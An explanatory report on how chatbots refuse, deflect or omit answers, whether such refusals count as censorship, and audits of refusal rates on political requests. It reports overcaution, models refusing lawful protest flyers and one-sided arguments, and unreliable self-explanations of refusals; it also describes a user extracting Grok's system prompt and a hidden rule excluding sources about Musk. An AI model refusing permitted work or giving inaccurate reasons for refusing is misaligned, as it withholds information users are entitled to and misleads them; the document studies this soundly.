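# Chatbot refusals, output filtering and the reach of misinformation law

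## How does a chatbot come to refuse, filter or leave out an answer?

A chatbot uses a large language model to answer questions in ordinary written language. A large language model is software that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce a reply one word or part of a word at a time. AI search products first search the web, and the model then writes its answer from the pages found. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok can all do this. The provider is the company that trains a model or offers it to the public. The foundation model is the general-purpose model underneath a chatbot, which many other products may also use.

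None of these products answers everything. In a refusal, the model declines to do what the user asked, with or without giving a reason. In a deflection, it changes the subject or answers a safer question without openly refusing. In an omission, it leaves out relevant facts or sources. An omission is harder to spot than a refusal or deflection because the answer looks complete, so the user usually doesn't know to look elsewhere.

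### True, false and unlawful answers

Suppose a user asks an AI search product, "Did the minister lie about the vaccine?" The question concerns both a medical fact and the minister's honesty, and a reply could get either wrong.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive, which is roughly what the user suspects the minister of doing. A chatbot that repeats a wrong figure from a website produces misinformation. Disinformation requires a person who intends to deceive, such as a campaigner who has the chatbot write fake patient testimonies.

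In most democracies, much misinformation is lawful, such as wrongly telling friends that a vaccine does not work. The law restricts narrower kinds of falsehood. Defamation is, broadly, a false statement of fact that damages an identifiable person's reputation. Fraud is deception for gain, such as selling a cure that the seller knows is useless. A business can also owe compensation for careless false statements to its customers. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

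A chatbot's false claim that a minister lied might defame the minister, whereas a false claim about a vaccine's side effects would ordinarily defame nobody. A cautious provider therefore has a legal reason to hold back on the question about the minister that it may not have on the question about the vaccine.

### One question, layer by layer

Restriction can begin when the provider collects and filters the training data. If the data includes a ministry's press releases but not the newspapers that disputed them, the model has little to draw on for the other side, even if nobody intended the omission. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which even Western models avoided topics that China prohibits when the question came in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese. Censorship of the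 source text had apparently affected models whose makers were under no order to censor. Only whoever trains the model can correct such a gap at its source, and a new training run can take months. Users cannot detect the gap from a single answer.

The next stage is preference training. The provider shows the model examples of good answers, then has human raters compare answers, or uses written principles instead, and adjusts the model towards the preferred kind. If the raters mark down replies that accuse politicians, or the principles discourage them, the model will tend to hedge about the minister. According to Lin, this training changes the same weights, the numbers inside the model, that hold its knowledge and skills, so the common picture of a removable safety filter over a neutral core is a misconception. A further round is much faster than training a new model, but still requires training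 and testing. If the provider has published the weights, outsiders can retrain them too. The user may notice a refusal, but because the model's wording is partly random, a second attempt may produce a different refusal or an answer.

Providers have also changed what they train for. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method, used from GPT-5 on, that penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards helpful answers, including those that help indirectly. Models trained this way give fewer flat refusals and more redirections and partial answers. The method targets dangerous requests rather than political ones, and OpenAI reports that it made the model safer and more useful. A count of open refusals therefore captures less of what a model leaves out than it once did.

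The system prompt is a set of plain-language instructions from the provider that the software places before every conversation. One instruction not to speculate about the honesty of public officials would be enough to change the answer about the minister. An employee with access can add it for every user in minutes. A business that builds a product on the model can also write its own instructions. Unless the company publishes the prompt, users can only guess its contents from the replies.

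In an AI search product, the question then goes to a search engine. The software ranks the results and passes some of them to the model, which writes from those pages and from what it learned in training. An investigation into the minister can be missing from the answer because the search index lacks it, its publisher blocks automated visitors, it ranks too low, or someone put the site on an exclusion list. The provider or its search supplier can quickly change a ranking rule or a list without retraining the model. The answer may list the sources the model used, but not those it never received. A user who suspects a gap can run an ordinary web search and compare.

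The model then writes its reply, which reflects the combined effects of every earlier stage. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, observed deflection at this stage. In early 2025 they took 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had censored articles and asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that prints its intermediate reasoning before its answer, to comment on each. On 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning addressed the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Another 12 topics produced an error message or a blank. Twenty harmless comparison topics produced neither result. Keyword counting is imprecise, since a paraphrase can stay on topic without using any of the keywords, but it doesn't require guessing what the model "knew", because the material was in the printed reasoning.

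Most products give no such view, so users can spot omissions only by comparing answers. Noels and colleagues asked many models about the same political figures and flagged a model when it left out something that most of the others mentioned. Ordinary users rarely do this. Open refusal may also be giving way to subtler ways of withholding information. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that read images as well as text. Across the generations, the models refused politically sensitive material less often and more often gave fluent answers that advanced the Chinese government's account. The four models differ in size and partly in design, so the trend may not reflect a decision by Alibaba. Whatever the cause, users lose the signal that something is missing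 when a model gives such an answer instead of refusing.

The last stage is the output filter, separate software that checks the model's answer and can block or replace it before or after the user sees it. Similar filters can check the user's question before it reaches the model. Engineers can change a filter's word list or threshold without changing the model. Lin describes how filters in DeepSeek's official app interrupt or overwrite responses on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Users will almost certainly notice if half an answer vanishes, but a stock sentence in place of the answer is easier to mistake for the model's own reply. Noels and colleagues treat error messages, and identical refusals to quite different questions, as signs of an outside filter, and they attribute refusals in varied wording to training. This is a sensible working assumption, but they do not prove it.

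Visible filters of this kind seem to account for a small share of refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models through a developers' interface. The models complied, at least in part, with 21% of the requests, and a separate safety filter blocked 2%. In nearly all the remaining cases, the model itself produced the non-compliant reply. The proportions could be quite different for political questions in a consumer app.

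### The Grok instruction of February 2025

The best-documented case of source exclusion involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking". Days after the release of Grok 3, a user of X, Musk's social network, asked it who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print all its instructions for choosing sources. According to eWeek, the reply contained a rule the user had not written: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

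A printout like that proves little alone, because a model can invent instructions. But Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed on X that the rule had been in the system prompt. He blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. In another post he wrote that this person had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The Independent's *Elon Musk's Grok AI was specifically instructed not to say he spread misinformation* reports his statement that xAI reverted the change once users pointed it out and that Musk "was not involved at any point". The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) adds that the company's review process had missed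 the edit. The reports agree on the rule and its removal, but they all rely on Babuschkin for who wrote it and why.

The rule was in the system prompt and affected retrieval. It removed the sources that would have supported a statement about Musk, but did not forbid any such statement. A user who never asked for the instructions would have received an ordinary-looking answer. The rule also left the model's weights unchanged, and when Nolan questioned Grok for the report of 24 February, the reply was that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

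Users noticed this one because they could read the prompt. Babuschkin wrote that xAI leaves its prompts unprotected so that people can see what the company asks of Grok. However, The Decoder noted that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin explained as a way to keep Grok from including it in replies by accident. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Willison (2025) noted that Babuschkin's post about unprotected prompts was gone from X by July 2025. Willison also found that xAI updated its public archive of prompts by hand, and that the archive lacked a line xAI itself had quoted from the prompt behind a later scandal.

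In April 2025 The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk or Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X and now called the question inconclusive. The Decoder inferred that the change was deliberate because Grok gave the new answer consistently. It may have been deliberate, but an outsider could not easily tell whether it came from a new prompt, new training or different search results.

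### Which restrictions travel

xAI could undo the February rule with one edit because the rule lived in xAI's own serving software, the programs that run the model and deliver its answers. Weights are different. They are a file, and whoever copies the file gets whatever training put into it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, draw the consequence: a restriction in the serving software binds only the provider's own service, while one in the weights goes along with every copy and every product that someone builds on it. They concede that their experiments cannot separate the two layers. They did find that Chinese models refused a request more often when it concerned China than when the same request concerned another country, and that the gap appeared even in models with downloadable weights.

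If a newspaper downloads DeepSeek-R1 and runs it on its own machines to answer readers' questions, it avoids the app's overwriting filter, which runs on DeepSeek's servers. But the model still has its trained-in refusals and party-line answers, and Qiu and colleagues warn that the newspaper and its readers may not realise this. Someone who knows about these restrictions can remove them by retraining or editing the model. Lin reports that independent groups have done this with R1, so that it answers political questions while keeping most of its other abilities.

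Many businesses rent a model instead of holding a copy and send each question to the provider's servers, so the provider's filters can affect their products too. Some of the DeepSeek errors that Qiu and colleagues recorded came through this route. Businesses may get more control than the public does. Noels and colleagues could switch off most of Gemini's safety filters through the developers' interface, but people using the app could not. When a model is closed, meaning that the provider does not release its weights, outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a refusal comes from training or from a filter.

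### Why the stated reason is weak evidence

A user can ask a chatbot why it refused, but has no way to check whether the reason it gives is right. Li and colleagues sorted refusals into those that claim an inability, cite a policy, raise an ethical objection or give no reason. Most of the models they tested relied mainly on ethical objections. For the minister, a chatbot might answer "I have no access to current information", "my guidelines do not allow this" or "it would be unfair to accuse someone", each of which points to a different cause.

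A chatbot's explanation for a refusal may not give the real reason, because the model generates it as a plausible continuation, like the rest of its text, and has no log of its own training to consult. If an outside filter replaced the answer, an employee may have written the message on the screen in advance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' self-explanations, adds that models tend to agree with the user and make things up, and that they can give a different explanation when asked the same question again.

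A model's explanations of its own decisions can still help predict its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. Across 18 models, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction, and they helped more than explanations by other models. But 5 to 15% of explanations misled all five observer models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians. The tests covered decisions about health, business and ethics rather than refusals, and an explanation can help predict behaviour without identifying which layer caused it. There is direct reason to doubt explanations of refusals, because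 the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) records models citing general rules against criticism of named leaders that they did not apply to other leaders.

In an example from Willison's post, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, a later version, to show its system prompt, and it replied that it could not. When the user asked whether this was because the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, Grok answered "Yes." Willison first took this as a sign of deliberate secrecy, then added that a display bug might be the cause.

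## When is a chatbot's refusal censorship?

In March 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to write flyers for protests in ten jurisdictions. It sent the requests in English from an Australian internet address. When it asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Google's Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not generate content that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws". Thailand enforces laws against lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, but a user in Australia lives under different laws.

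Whether that refusal was censorship depends partly on the definition and partly on what happened inside Google, which the reply does not reveal.

### Two definitions

Under the narrow definition of censorship, only a government can censor. Oklahoma State University's *Defining Censorship* quotes a version of the broad definition, which allows that anyone can censor, including churches, private pressure groups and even writers themselves.

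The Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Censorship* states the narrow view bluntly: "No private action is censorship." On this view, a government can silence people by force, whereas a company can only decline to help them, which is part of its own freedom. The Ayn Rand Institute's *Blacklists Are Not Censorship* adds that talk of private censorship weakens the case against state censorship, which no longer seems distinctive if everyone is already a victim. But the example it defends, a library that filtered websites, fits this argument poorly because the library was public. The Institute replies that people could still read the sites elsewhere, which changes the test from who restricts the speech to whether it remains available.

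In *On "Censorship"*, the legal scholar Zick accepts that private suppression can damage a culture of free speech, but he wants to distinguish it from official punishment, which is what the First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains.

The best argument for the narrow definition is that the provider has its own right to free speech. A group of New York residents who wrote in favour of democracy in China sued Baidu, the Chinese search company, for $16 million because its results in the United States left out their work. They alleged that Baidu did this on the Chinese government's behalf. Judge Furman (2014) dismissed the suit in *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al*, ruling that the First Amendment protected Baidu's alleged choice of which political ideas to show as an editorial judgment, like a newspaper's choice of stories. Furman added in a footnote that acting for China made no difference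 to Baidu's rights. Baidu also could not keep the plaintiffs' writings off the internet altogether.

On that reasoning, an American court might let Google refuse the flyer for any reason, even to please the Thai government. But Furman confined the ruling to Baidu's circumstances, and courts may not treat a chatbot's sentences the same way. Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) describes a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide in which the judge rejected a free-speech defence from the chatbot company Character.ai. Any free-speech right would belong to the company, not the chatbot. The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre told Index that it is "a hard 'no' that AI has human rights".

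A company's legal right to refuse a request also doesn't settle whether the refusal is censorship. Furman decided what a court may punish, and a company could censor without breaking the law.

In *Private Censorship*, the philosopher Messina argues that people censor when they try to suppress an expression because they think it dangerous, because it threatens a moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or because it hurts their own material interests. By this definition, an editor who rejects an article for lack of space does not censor it, but CBS did censor a musical short about Chinese censorship when it cut the short from one of its series. Messina uses the word descriptively and treats whether the censorship is justified as a separate question. For example, a network that cuts working bomb instructions from a drama is right to do so, even though it is censoring them.

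The best argument for this broad definition starts with the harm to people who are kept from hearing opinions or finding information. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher on whom Messina draws, held that silencing an opinion deprives people of a truth if the opinion is right, and of a clearer grasp of the truth if it is wrong. He thought social pressure could silence opinions as thoroughly as law. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) make a similar point about chatbots in terms of rights. They argue that people have a right to seek and receive information, and that a restrictive chatbot narrows what users can find, whoever wanted the restriction. They also grant that companies have their own freedom of expression, so the user's interest doesn't automatically take priority.

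Messina does not want the law to treat companies like states, because a ban on private censorship would make companies carry views they loathe and give governments a new power over editors. It is also usually easier to leave a company than a country. That last argument is weaker for chatbots than for newspapers, because the Australian user who opens another app may get the same refusal if it runs on the same foundation model.

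### From a government order to a company's own choice

Knowing the state's part in a refusal settles much of the disagreement over whether it is censorship. Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) distinguishes old-school regulation, which punishes speakers, from new-school regulation, which targets the companies that carry speech. Kreimer's *Censorship by Proxy* (2006) had already named the second method. Governments that cannot easily reach an anonymous or foreign speaker look for a weak link between speaker and audience, and enlist a private company there as censor. A chatbot provider is a new link of this kind. The state's role in a refusal can range from total to none, and the flyer refusal could fall anywhere in that range.

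If Thai officials had ordered Google to stop Gemini criticising the king, and Google had complied, that would have been government censorship on either definition. The proof would be the order itself, an entry in Google's published record of government requests, or a change in Gemini's answers soon after a known demand. If the order covered only users in Thailand and Google applied it worldwide because that was simpler, Google would share responsibility for what happened to the Australian.

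A government can also pass a law and leave the censoring to the company. One of Balkin's examples is Germany's NetzDG, a 2017 law that required social media companies to take down several kinds of illegal speech within 24 hours of a complaint. An employee or an algorithm then decides what a court would otherwise decide. Balkin compares this to the licensing of printing presses in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. If a Thai statute required AI services to prevent insults to the monarchy without defining them, Google would have to write the list of forbidden requests itself. Liu and colleagues expect such lists to be broad, because a provider takes a legal risk whenever it lets prohibited content through. The state would still be the cause of the refusals, and showing this would require both the statute and an internal rule or set of test questions that Google wrote to comply with it.

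Collateral censorship occurs when a company suppresses other people's speech because it fears liability. Balkin credits the term to the law professor Michael Meyerson and describes the mechanism as the state targeting A to control the speech of B. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, explains why A then suppresses more than B would. The operator of a message board gains almost nothing from any single comment but could lose a lawsuit over it, so it deletes an accurate report of corporate wrongdoing along with an invented rumour. The commenter who wrote the report cares about it and might have taken the risk. Wu regards holding back one's own words for fear of being sued as self-censorship, and if that goes too far, the remedy is to change the liability rule itself.

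The concept therefore fits only a company that stands between speakers and their audience. Balkin sees no special problem when a newspaper answers for its own reporters, and Wu would treat any company with a speaker's incentives as a speaker. A chatbot provider can be in either position. When a search product answers a factual question under Google's name, Google is closer to the newspaper. With the flyer, Google seems closer to Wu's message board, because Gemini would compose the text but the protester would hand it out as their own message, and Google gains little from one flyer but may bear some of the risk. If Google refused the flyer because it feared prosecution in Thailand, the Australian's lawful request would be a fair example of collateral damage. Internal legal advice or a risk assessment would show that this was the reason, as would a drop in refusals after the liability eased.

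Jawboning occurs when officials press a company informally, with no law required, and the company gives in because of what they might do next. According to Reason magazine, Senator Dianne Feinstein told Facebook, Google and Twitter at a hearing that they had to act on misuse of their platforms, "or we will". Some writers use the term more broadly. The R Street Institute's *Jawboning in Plain Sight* (2024) applies it to the pressure that US copyright law puts on intermediaries, which this section would class as fear of liability. In the Thai case, a minister might complain about Gemini at a meeting on Google's business in the country. The evidence would be emails, minutes and the timing of any change, and the main thing to look for would be a threat. If the minister merely offered an argument that Google found convincing, that would be persuasion, which on Messina's account is not censorship.

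The model may also have absorbed the restriction from censored training text, without anyone at Google choosing it. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that state-controlled media appears in training data and can make a model more favorable to the institutions it promotes. Google is also among the providers that tell users not to break local laws. A model trained to follow such a rule might apply Thai law to someone in Australia, though this explanation is speculative. Oversight Board member Suzor, in *An Export We Don't Want*, thinks that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects the Board found. The Board nevertheless writes that these effects "could constitute censorship-by-proxy", whether or not they are intended. That extends the phrase well beyond Kreimer's meaning, in which a government recruits the proxy. An absorbed restriction does not meet even Messina's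 broad definition, because nobody is trying to suppress anything. Thailand did censor its own writers, and the refusal could be a distant effect of that censorship. To test this, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models with and without the suspect text. If Google learned of the effect and chose to leave it in place, the restriction would become a company decision.

Finally, Google might simply not want its product to write protest flyers against heads of state. This is never censorship on the narrow definition, but on Messina's it depends on the reason. A tool built only to write recipes could turn down the flyer as off-topic without censoring anyone, but a refusal meant to protect sales in Thailand would count. A published rule that predates any contact with officials and protects every monarch equally would be good evidence of a free choice. A rule that protected only the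 Thai king would be weaker evidence. An essay excerpted in beSpacific's *Tools for Thinking About Censorship* argues against any line between state and private censorship, because outside powers deliberately cultivate most self-censorship. The argument has some merit, since a company that has watched others lose a market may censor itself without being asked by an official. But it only justifies looking for the state's influence, not assuming it.

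Any of these histories could produce the same message on the user's screen. The Board had switched off the cloud service's optional safety filters, which makes it more likely that the refusal came from the model itself, but a model can learn to refuse by accident or because someone ordered it. Outside evidence is also harder to gather than it was for social media. Liu and colleagues note that researchers can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the user who asked sees a refusal. The Board says it cannot determine the cause.

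### What human rights law expects

Human rights law offers a way to judge a restriction without first settling what to call it. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A state may limit that freedom only if the limit passes a test that the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) sets out in detail. The European Audiovisual Observatory summarises its parts:

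- Legality: a law must provide for the restriction, and must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
- Legitimate aim: the restriction must serve one of the purposes in the treaty. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe's *General comment No. 34 on Article 19 ICCPR* lists these as the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals.
- Necessity and proportionality: the aim must actually require the restriction, and the restriction must go no further than the aim requires.

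A Thai order against the flyer might pass the early parts of the test, because there is a law behind it and the government could cite the king's reputation or public order. It would fail on necessity, because the Committee regards heads of state as legitimate targets of criticism and has voiced concern about lèse-majesté laws in particular. Applying the order to a user in Australia would be even harder to defend, since it would suppress speech far from any disorder the Thai government could claim to prevent.

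The Covenant binds states, not companies, but Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama used it as a standard while conceding that its drafters did not have chatbots in mind. They compared the published policies of six chatbots with it in January 2024. All six had rules on misinformation and disinformation, but none defined the terms clearly and named the harms at stake, as free-expression experts advise. A law that vague would fail the legality test.

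Companies do have responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not a treaty and carry no penalties. Under Principle 23, a company that faces conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour internationally recognised human rights. Principle 19 concerns harms a company is linked to through its business relationships. The Oversight Board reads it as covering the products that clients build on a model. On that reading, Google would owe some explanation to a campaign group whose flyer-writing app refused a request because the underlying model did.

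For the flyer, Google's steps under the Principles would depend on the cause of the refusal. If the cause was an order, Google could contest the order and, if it had to comply, limit the refusal to users in Thailand. Social media companies already do this by geo-blocking, which hides a post in one country and leaves it up elsewhere. A chatbot provider can do the same only if the restriction is in its serving software and not in the model's weights. If the refusal came from training data, Google would be responsible for testing for such effects and correcting them.

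The Board also wants providers to publish government requests that affect a model at any stage, including training. When a legal restriction has shaped an answer, it wants providers to tell users and name the country and the rule. Gemini's reply about lèse-majesté resembles such a notice, but the model generated it, and models' explanations of their own refusals are unreliable. A notice that users could trust would have to come from the system that applied the restriction.

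### Does the word lose its meaning?

The usual objection to the broad definition is that if everything counts as censorship, calling something censorship no longer condemns it. The introduction to Getty's essay collection *Censorship and Silencing* traces how scholars influenced by the philosopher Michel Foucault came to find censorship in every rule about who may speak and how. Their work revealed a good deal about power, but if censorship is unavoidable, nobody can sensibly oppose it. According to the introduction, this approach also tends to "flatten distinctions among kinds of power", so that a prison sentence and a publisher's rejection look alike. One contributor, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, suggests that the word "censorship" describes very little and mostly expresses a judgment about who ought to decide.

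Messina's test of reasons is meant to meet this objection, and it excludes things such as rules of order and ordinary editing, but it is still broad. The Washington Examiner's *Does it take a government to censor?* objects that it counts commercial decisions that worry nobody as censorship, along with those that should worry people. Chatbots make the problem worse, because providers routinely train them to refuse dangerous requests. On Messina's definition, refusing to explain how to make nerve gas is censorship, and so is protecting sales by refusing to criticise a king. Messina can say that the first refusal is justified and the second is not, but most readers take the word "censorship" as an accusation.

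The objection holds for refusals as a class, but it does not justify the strictest form of the narrow definition. If only a formal government act counted, a minister could get the flyer suppressed with an informal threat and no one could call it censorship. It makes more sense to call a refusal censorship, without qualification, when a state's order, statute, liability rule or threat caused it, and to describe a company's own decision as the company's, with the reason if it is known. By that standard, Gemini's refusal of the Thai flyer is a suspected case. The refusal is in line with Thai law, but the Board found no evidence of how the law might have led to it.

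## How often do chatbots withhold lawful political speech and information?

The request for a flyer against the Thai king was one of more than 13,500 that the Oversight Board sent to ten models in March 2026. An audit like this measures refusal rates only for the prompts the researchers chose. None of the audits below used real users' conversations, and most deliberately covered contentious subjects, so they cannot show how often chatbots refuse ordinary users. They are more useful for comparing models, subjects and kinds of request.

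### Flyers and limericks against governments

The ten models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board chose five jurisdictions that have and enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or barely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each jurisdiction, it picked four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general.

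Two of the seven prompts asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two asked for an argument that violence against the target is justified and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. The Board sent every combination five times to allow for random variation, making 14,000 requests in total, of which 476 failed for technical reasons. Automatic classifiers sorted the remaining 13,524 responses into refusals and compliance, and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

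The models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for a restrictive jurisdiction as for a permissive one. The estimate is rough because it is based on only ten jurisdictions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27.

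The other prompts showed no such gap. Models refused 41% of the opinion requests in both groups, and they refused 94% of the violent requests about permissive jurisdictions and 92% of those about restrictive ones. The opinion figure overstates how much information the models withheld, because the Board counted an answer as a refusal if it gave reasons on both sides, such as the case for and against a president, without settling on yes or no. The violent requests are a poor measure of how often models withhold lawful political speech, since some of the requested content could amount to incitement.

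The averages for flyers and limericks also hide large differences between models. The Board's text gives both rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
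| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |

GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests regardless of the country, which looks like general caution about political material. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about the permissive jurisdictions but nearly a third of those about the others. A model's rank also depends on the task. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and limerick, yet it was among the models least likely to give a political opinion.

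Taiwan does not fit the pattern, because it has strong protections for free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive five. Anthropic's models contributed most to Taiwan's high rate. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5%, compared with 7.5%. The Board's table of the Taiwan figures appears to swap the labels of the Gemini and DeepSeek models, and those of the two GPT models. For example, it shows refusals by Gemini 3 Flash, which refused none according to the text. The rows for Anthropic's models match the text.

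Speech laws cannot explain the Taiwan result. Perhaps the models learned from their training text that anything about Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, is sensitive, but the Board did not test this. Turkey also fits the legal explanation poorly. The Board classed it as restrictive because it enforces its laws, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick both wrote all five flyers requested against President Erdoğan, while refusing all five against King Sihamoni of Cambodia. The Board's grouping by law predicts the average well but individual countries less well, so something else that the restrictive countries tend to share may explain part of the pattern.

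The Board used the developers' programming interface with the optional filters off, so a consumer app may refuse more than these figures suggest. The results might also have differed in languages other than English, such as Thai or Turkish. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a separate *Nature* study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

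By June 2026, when de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) ran the tests for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue study *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, all six providers had newer default models than those the Board had tried.

### Does a refusal protect the user?

Many of the refusals cited safety. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand, saying that it "could put people at risk". The Board treats such refusals as an extension of Thai law to a user in Australia, and suggests that people planning a demonstration in Brisbane might get less help. But its flyer prompt began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned. Taken at face value, this implied that someone was about to hand out the flyer in Thailand, where that person could go to prison. Because the request itself implied this danger, the test does not show what the models would do for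 a protest in Brisbane. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which is consistent with a concern for safety, although they may simply avoid anything that helps people to organise.

Protecting the user is a weak justification for these refusals, though. They did not closely match the legal risk. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write four of five flyers against President Lai of Taiwan, who can be criticised without legal risk, while Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote Turkish flyers that carried a real risk. A warning about the law would also have protected the user, who may be better placed than the model to judge the risks and may have decided to accept them.

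Concern for safety also seems to have affected the models' opinions. When the Board asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest, the models answered "no" more often for restrictive governments than for permissive ones. The rationale mentioned risk in 133 of the 232 "no" answers about restrictive governments, compared with 18 of the 145 about permissive ones. If these rationales can be trusted, the models confused whether a protest is dangerous to join with whether it has good reasons behind it.

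### Arguing both sides of a dispute

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tests whether chatbots will give arguments for contested views on topics such as abortion, colonialism and the origin of COVID-19. In its first test, from February 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama gave five chatbots 28 prompts each. Ten prompts asked what arguments people make for a view, and 18 asked for a Facebook post defending one.

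The chatbots refused 41% of the prompts. Nearly all the refusals were of requests to write posts, and Anthropic's Claude wrote none of the posts. Many of the refusals were one-sided. Four of the five chatbots wrote a post in favour of letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments, but none wrote a post against it. Only AI21 Labs' chatbot would write that COVID-19 had leaked from a Chinese laboratory, while four would write that it had not. The think tank called this evidence anecdotal, and with so few prompts a single topic could shift a chatbot's score by several points.

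In the second, larger test, in August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) sent 64 prompts to each of eight models, again asking for arguments or posts. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it did the task and added counterarguments. The table shows the share of prompts that each model accepted, with the 2024 score of the same company's chatbot where there is one.

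| Model | Arguments (24) | Posts (40) | All 64 prompts | Company's score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
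| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

All six American and French models explained the arguments for every view they were asked about, though some would not help advocate certain views. Only the two Chinese models refused to explain arguments, and they did so only on subjects that are sensitive in China.

Between the two tests, Google's and Anthropic's scores roughly doubled and OpenAI's rose by nine points. The prompts differed, so the size of the change is uncertain. The direction is more certain, because Claude went from writing none of the posts to writing more than half. The second test used the programming interface, but the researchers found similar refusal rates when they typed a sample of 12 prompts into each chatbot by hand.

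The think tank also published an overall ranking of "free-speech culture", in which Grok 4 came first with 65% of the possible points and Qwen last with 22%. The prompts counted for only 16 of the 66 points. The rest depended on matters such as the company's published policies, its openness about training and its support for different languages, so the ranking does not show how much the models answer. Mistral's model accepted 95% of the prompts but came sixth, while Claude accepted 73% and came third.

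In both tests, the researchers picked the topics themselves. In a companion chapter, *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro of Princeton University took their topics from the news. They sampled 50 headlines from 30 American outlets across the political spectrum, had models turn these into 264 opinion questions, and asked four models to answer each question both ways and write a social media post for each side.

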